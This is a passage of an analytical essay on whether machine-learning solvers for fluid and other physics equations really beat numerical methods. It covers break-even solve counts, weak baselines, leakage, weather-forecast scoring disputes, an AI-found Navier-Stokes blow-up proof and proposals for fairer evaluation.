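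The break-even numbers for the periodic problems may even be too low. When Zhang and colleagues coarsened the grid for these problems, they kept the original short time step, so their Navier-Stokes solver took 1,000 steps on every grid. DPOT's results show the effect. It had an error of 4.6% at the smallest budget and broke even after 41,700 solves, which implies that a solve matched to its accuracy took at least 0.024 seconds, more than half as long as a full-accuracy solve. A longer time step might well have made the baseline faster and raised the break-even number.

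FFNO's figure for BreakFlow also looks wrong. A less accurate network should be compared with a faster baseline, yet FFNO, with an average error of 11%, appears to have been compared with one that took 137 seconds, while the figures for the more accurate Poseidon models imply 121 seconds. With a consistent baseline, FFNO would need at least about 3,500 solves. This doesn't affect the overall result, but it removes the evidence for Zhang and colleagues' remark that FFNO was the most cost-effective model at the largest budget.

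### Do harder problems favour the network?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that learned solvers become more worthwhile as problems get harder. They varied the difficulty in three ways, and the break-even number fell each time. The first was to add dimensions. On the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, FFNO never broke even in one dimension, but it did after 7.3 million solves in two dimensions and 94,000 in three. The other two were to lengthen the Gray-Scott simulations and to raise the Reynolds number in BreakFlow. The Reynolds number measures how strongly a fluid's momentum outweighs its viscosity, and at higher values vortices form behind the obstacles. In all three tests, the computation needed for the numerical solver grew much faster than that needed for the network.

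The BreakFlow results are less encouraging once the errors are included. These are the figures for FFNO at the largest budget:

| Reynolds number | Break-even number | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 10–40 | 8,783 | 0.4% |
| 40–90 | 4,242 | 3.9% |
| 90–160 | 2,510 | 28% |

The network needs the fewest solves to break even on the flows it predicts worst. It breaks even there after 2,510 solves, but with an average error of 28%, which few engineers would accept. The largest Poseidon model had an average error of 11% in the same range. Across all of BreakFlow, the largest error on a single case was 44% for that model and 545% for FFNO, while predicting zero everywhere would give an error of 100%. When Zhang and colleagues matched the two methods on their worst errors instead of their averages, every model needed about 28,000 solves or more to break even.

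The error measure may also make the numerical baseline look worse than it is. If a coarse simulation produces the right vortices slightly too late, a point-by-point comparison gives a large error, even though the average force on the obstacle could be almost correct. An engineer who only needs that force could use a simulation that needs much less computation than the one in the comparison.

The training budgets leave out pretraining and the search for good training settings. Zhang and colleagues treat the pretraining of Poseidon and HalfWalrus as shared among many users. Leaving it out matters little for the BreakFlow result, since FFNO and EddyFormer had no pretraining and also broke even after a few thousand solves. The search for settings affects every model. If a team made ten full-length training runs on BreakFlow before settling on one Poseidon model, the model's break-even number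 would rise from about 3,500 solves to about 17,000.

Huang and colleagues found a case in which a larger problem made it harder for the network to break even. They trained Fourier neural operators on Darcy flow at several resolutions. With 1,000 training examples, the break-even number rose from 31,000 on a 64 × 64 grid to 920,000 on a 512 × 512 grid. The network's error hardly changed, because it depended mainly on the number of examples. A numerical solver matched to that error could therefore stay on a coarse grid, while the network became slower and took more computation to train. With 500 examples or fewer on the finest grid, the network never broke even.

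The two results are compatible. A finer grid gives the network no advantage if a coarse numerical solution is already good enough, but the network does have an advantage on flows that coarse simulations get badly wrong, as long as it can get them right. BreakFlow is only a first step towards testing this on industrial problems, because its Reynolds numbers stop at 160, while a car on a motorway has a Reynolds number in the millions.

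Newer methods are also starting to face stricter comparisons. In *Generalized Neural Operator for Parametric and Boundary-Value Problems*, Li, Sun and Wang (2026) timed their network against numerical solvers whose grids they coarsened from 128 × 128 to 100 × 100 or 70 × 70 to match the network's accuracy. The network was about twice as fast on the heat equation and four times as fast on the advection equation. They describe these speedups as modest compared with those in some earlier papers, and they are close to those in the papers the 2024 review graded as fair. Accuracy was a bigger problem. When both the equation's parameters and its boundary conditions varied, the network's mean squared error on the heat equation was 36% of the variance of the solution.

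Huang and colleagues reproduced another learned solver, a network built around a Green's function (a formula for how a source at one point affects the solution elsewhere). The original study had no numerical baseline, so they added a finite element solver, which took 4.35 milliseconds per solve. The network took 2.82 milliseconds, but preparing its input raised the total to 28 milliseconds, so it could never save enough time to make up for its seven hours of training. Even without the preparation time, it would have needed 16 million solves to do so. The reproduced squared errors were also 1.8 to 40 times larger than the published ones on every non-trivial case. However, the test problem had only 47 unknowns, and Huang and colleagues leave open whether the network could save time overall on a problem that takes a lot of computation to solve numerically.

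## How far the lesson extends to other claims about AI in science

McGreivy and Hakim studied only fluid equations, so their figure of 60 papers out of 76 does not show how reliable AI research is in chemistry or medicine. But in his May 2025 essay, McGreivy argued that some of what he had learned applies across science, and that AI has generally been less successful in science than it appears.

His explanation begins with what scientists stand to gain. The share of scientific publications using AI rose from 2% in 2015 to almost 8% in 2022, but he doubts that the rise shows how useful AI is. Scientists who use AI receive three times as many citations on average as those who don't, and he admits he moved into machine learning mainly for the salaries, job prospects and prestige. Researchers who start with a method also tend to seek problems that suit it, and some of those problems already have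 good solutions.

The people who evaluate a model often benefit if it does well, and they rarely publish its failures. When McGreivy couldn't get PINNs to work, he learned that a friend at another university had also failed, yet it took four years for anyone to publish a paper on how PINNs fail. He sees four recurring faults in the results that are published: data leakage (information reaching a model that it would not have in real use), weak baselines, cherry-picking and misreporting.

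McGreivy was writing about special-purpose models, such as PINNs or AlphaFold (DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures), not about using chatbots for background reading or grant proposals. He expected AI to be "a normal tool of incremental, uneven scientific progress" unless there were major breakthroughs in advanced AI, which he thought unlikely.

### Leakage and a disputed discovery

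Data leakage has affected research in many fields. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines it as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and what it predicts, created by how researchers collected or prepared the data. The relationship is absent from new data, so the model scores better in the test than it would in use. In one study, the data used to predict whether patients had hypertension included their use of hypertension drugs. In another, researchers claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients, but tested the model on tissue images from patients who were also in the training data.

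Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 papers, covering 17 fields, that together documented leakage in 294 studies. McGreivy cites a later version of their list with 648 papers in 30 fields. These totals don't show how common leakage is, because Kapoor and Narayanan searched for reviews that had already found problems. They regard their count as a lower bound, partly because most of those reviewers read only the papers, not the code.

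Kapoor and Narayanan's own case study is about predicting civil wars. Political scientists believed that complex machine-learning models did this far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method that computes a probability from a weighted sum of the inputs. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined the papers that claimed this advantage, all from leading journals, and corrected the leakage. The errors had affected some of the logistic regression models too, but once they were fixed, the complex models did not perform substantively better in any of the papers.

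As in the fluid papers, an apparent advantage over an older method disappeared under a fair test. But the cause here was leakage rather than a weak baseline. Leakage can make the new model look better than it is, so a reader who checks only the baseline will miss it.

The dispute over DeepMind's crystals involved a third problem, the meaning of "discovery". In 2023 the company announced 2.2 million new crystal structures and described them as a tenfold expansion of the stable materials known to humanity. According to McGreivy, materials scientists who analysed the compounds found them "mostly junk" and suggested that the paper reported no new materials. A structure that a computer predicts to be stable is only a candidate until someone makes it, and it may be a trivial variant of a known compound. Their criticism supports McGreivy's view that headline results can be too optimistic, but "mostly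 junk" is a general judgement and doesn't establish how many candidates were worthless.

### Protein folding and weather forecasting

The clearest success for a special-purpose model is in protein folding, where outsiders judged the results. Every two years, the organisers of a contest called CASP ask teams to predict protein structures that experimenters have determined but not yet published. The organisers choose the proteins and score every entry, so a team can't tune its model to the answers, pick its own rivals or leave out its worst cases. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that in most scientific uses of machine learning, by contrast, researchers have the whole dataset while they build the model.

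Clinical trials provide a similar outside check on drugs that AI helped to discover. McGreivy cites preliminary data in which these drugs did better than others in Phase I trials, which mainly test safety, but not in Phase II trials, which test whether a drug works.

Weather forecasting has a strong, well-known baseline, though no single blind contest. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs one of the leading physics-based models, and researchers routinely compare AI forecasts with it. They can also check forecasts against new observations every day. McGreivy accepts that AI forecasts have been up to 20% more accurate than physics-based ones, though at lower resolution.

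A learned weather model also has more room to improve on its competitor than a learned equation solver does. In a forward problem, a numerical solver usually produces both the training data and the reference answer, so the network can be faster than that solver but not more accurate. Weather forecasts are instead checked against the actual weather. Physics-based models make errors in predicting it, and a network trained on decades of past weather may avoid some of them.

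In June 2026, *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* (Dumé, 2026) reported that AI struggled with record-breaking weather that had no precedent in its training data. The lack of precedent is a plausible explanation, since the equations of motion apply to record temperatures as much as to ordinary ones, while a network is trained only on past weather.

Later studies traced much of the difference to the scoring. Many AI models produce a single forecast and, because of how they are trained, tend to predict something close to the average or median of the possible outcomes, so they forecast records less often than ECMWF's high-resolution physics model. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) reports that physics-based models usually win when researchers score only cases where an extreme event occurred. Under that rule, someone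 could forecast a record every day, never miss one, and not be penalised for the false alarms. AI models usually win under scores that penalise false alarms more heavily than misses. The forecasts contained similar amounts of information, and most of the difference in ranking came from how often each model predicted extremes.

One remedy is to convert each model's single forecasts into calibrated probabilities before scoring them. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) used a method of this kind and found that the AI models GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings. The ranking changed little at record-breaking thresholds.

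Another remedy is to test AI models that produce a range of possible outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares such models with ECMWF's ensemble, a set of physics-based forecasts that also represents a range of outcomes. The AI models forecast extreme heat, including records, better in every region and at every lead time examined. *Beyond the record* (2026) extends the result to most of the weather variables and lead times studied. The finding in favour of physics models therefore applies to single forecasts under particular scores, and no longer describes the best AI systems.

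Here a questionable comparison made AI look worse than it was. McGreivy and Hakim's definition of fairness covers this case, because it requires researchers neither to overestimate nor to underestimate either method.

### A theorem about the Navier-Stokes equations

In September 2026 AI produced a result about fluid equations that needed no baseline. OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that its system had proved that a solution of the three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equations can "blow up", meaning that the velocity becomes infinite after a finite time. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by Willison (2026) in a blog post of the same title, the agents took about 88 hours to find the proof. Writing and verifying it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, took another 17 hours.

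The theorem concerns a fluid that starts at rest and is stirred by a smooth force, which takes the place of gravity in the equations. The force is designed to drive the collapse. Schneider (2026), in *Headlines and inside stories*, explains that the total kinetic energy stays bounded even though the velocity does not. This is possible because the fast-moving region shrinks. A region of width $\ell$ moving at speed $U$ has kinetic energy proportional to

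$$U^2\ell^3,$$

so the speed can grow without limit as $\ell$ approaches zero, provided it grows no faster than $\ell^{-3/2}$. Whether blow-up can happen without such a force is still an open question.

A reader can trust this theorem without trusting OpenAI, because Lean rejects an invalid step whoever wrote it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. The announcement led to a dispute over credit with Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but this doesn't affect whether the theorem is true. A speedup claim has no safeguard comparable to Lean, because both run times can be correct even if the researchers chose a slow competitor.

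The proof contains no new method for computing a flow, so it does not make simulations faster, and engineers still need a numerical or learned solver. Schneider, a climate scientist at Caltech, says the proof also offers little to the study of turbulence. In a real fluid, the equations for incompressible flow stop being valid before anything becomes infinite. In turbulence, viscosity turns the energy of motion into heat at a small but finite scale, and the equations remain valid throughout.

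Schneider argues that the case for trusting a black-box prediction depends on how easily people can check it. They can check a weather forecast the next day and a protein structure by experiment. But an engineer must commit to an aircraft design before anyone can fly it, and a city must build storm drains decades before the rainfall they are meant for. In those cases, he wants a chain of reasoning from assumptions to prediction, with steps that people can test separately. Numerical solvers provide much of this, because mathematicians have established when the solvers' errors shrink as the grid becomes finer.

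Learned solvers are much harder to check in use than in research. A researcher can run an accurate simulation for each of a hundred test flows and measure the network's errors. An engineer who applies the network to a new design usually has to run the simulation that the network was supposed to replace, or trust that the new design resembles the tested ones. Hybrid solvers avoid this difficulty when they use a network only for a first guess, which a conventional solver then corrects.

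The proof also bears on McGreivy's forecast. He thought major breakthroughs in advanced AI were possible but unlikely, and sixteen months later there was one in mathematics. On 6 October, OpenAI released more than 700 research papers. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, wrote that AI is now "undeniably capable" of groundbreaking contributions across many areas of mathematics. He also noted that some of the papers are wrong, which is a reason to value computer-checked proofs. For mathematics, McGreivy was too cautious in expecting AI to be a normal, incremental tool.

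His criticism of special-purpose models is a separate matter. The Navier-Stokes proof came from a model that OpenAI had applied to several famous problems at once, not from a network trained to imitate a solver. Its success is not evidence for old speedup claims. It does make the record of neural operators and PINNs a less reliable guide to the future of AI in science, although researchers in most sciences have no equivalent of Lean and must still wait for experiments.

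### Causes and remedies

McGreivy and Hakim attribute weak baselines partly to how the field is divided. Machine-learning researchers often lack expertise in numerical methods, and few realise how difficult and important it is to choose a strong baseline. Numerical analysts could help by publishing speed comparisons, but they focus more on the theoretical properties of their algorithms.

The broader cause is that researchers have many choices to make and reasons to prefer positive results. A research team chooses the equation, the boundary conditions, the error measure and the experiments to report, and it can revise many of these choices after seeing the results. If each choice slightly favours a good outcome, the published result can be far too optimistic even if nobody meant to deceive. Prestigious venues reward new ideas and positive results, and jobs in the field depend on the belief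 that machine learning will be useful.

To counter this, McGreivy and Hakim suggest registered reports. Reviewers assess the question and the planned experiments before anyone runs them, and the journal or conference guarantees publication if the researchers follow the plan. A team then has less reason to hide a failure. Registered reports suit comparing finished solvers better than developing a new one, since developers learn from each failure and change the design.

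They also want funding agencies to pay specialists to set challenge problems, modeled on CASP. A good problem would be unsolved or extremely tedious to solve with standard methods, its solution could be checked, and scientists would agree that solving it was valuable. The small periodic flows in many papers don't meet the first requirement. A large industrial flow might, but someone would have to pay for reference simulations accurate enough to judge the entries.

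Wyder, Goldfeder and colleagues presented a related scheme at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms* (2025). Participants receive training data and submit predictions for a hidden test set, which an independent referee scores. When teams report their own results and can see the test set, they can retrain a model from different random starting values until it scores well, then report only that run. Hiding the test data addresses this problem.

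Wyder and colleagues tested twelve methods on the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, scoring each on forecasting, noisy data, scarce data and unfamiliar parameter values. A perfect average is 100, and predicting zero everywhere scores 0. The best method averaged 19, only five scored above 0, and the Fourier neural operator scored −19. The training sets were deliberately small, which handicaps large networks, so these scores do not show how well the methods could perform with plenty of data.

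The framework does little about weak baselines, however. Its baselines are simple guesses, such as zero or the average of the data, rather than numerical solvers. Wyder and colleagues recorded run times but left them out of the scores because they depend on hardware and software. A method could therefore rank first but be slower and less accurate than a conventional simulation. Wyder and colleagues had not set a date for opening the public competition when they published the paper.

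Members of the same team have since extended the framework to seismology and nuclear engineering. In *CTF4Nuclear*, Price, Riva and colleagues (2026) assembled data from five nuclear and fusion-related systems. They tested a range of methods on a simulated molten salt reactor. Only those based on Koopman theory, which represents complicated dynamics with a linear model, did better than predicting that nothing would change after the last observation. Price and colleagues criticize weak baselines, yet they repeat a claim that Fourier neural operators made plasma simulations a million times faster. McGreivy and Hakim had rated a claim of a millionfold speedup for plasma as unfair because the comparison did not follow the rule on equal accuracy.

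Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025), in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, deal more directly with speed. They adapt two practices from conventional simulation. Verification tests whether a model solves its equations correctly, and validation tests whether those are the right equations for the purpose. In the fifteenth of their 16 recommendations, the closest to McGreivy and Hakim's rules, they ask researchers to compare a learned model with state-of-the-art numerical methods, count the computation for data and training, and report negative results. They also object to dismissing training as "offline" computation, although they accept that it can be spread across many later studies.

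They urged journals to put such recommendations in their submission guidelines and funders to require verification plans. So far, uptake is mostly voluntary. GW Engineering's *New Research Outlines Recommendations for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (2026) announced in March that the report had appeared in *Machine Learning: Science and Technology*. Two months later, *Enabling Real-Time Training of a Wildfire-to-Smoke Map with Multilinear Operators* (2026) went through the recommendations one by one. This was a self-assessment, so a reader still has to check the evidence for each item. The 2026 studies that coarsened the numerical solver's grid to match the network's accuracy, or calculated a break-even number, are more direct signs of change.

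### Questions to ask about a claimed speedup

- How large was each method's error when the researchers timed it, and did they coarsen the numerical solver until the errors matched?
- Why is the chosen numerical method a fast one for this equation, and which others did they try?
- What hardware did each method run on, and could the numerical solver make good use of it?
- How many solves would repay the computation spent on data, training and the search for settings, and does any user need that many?
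- How bad is the worst prediction, and does the error measure reflect what the user needs to know?
- Who chose the test cases, and could the developers see them while they were building the model?
- On which problems did the method fail?
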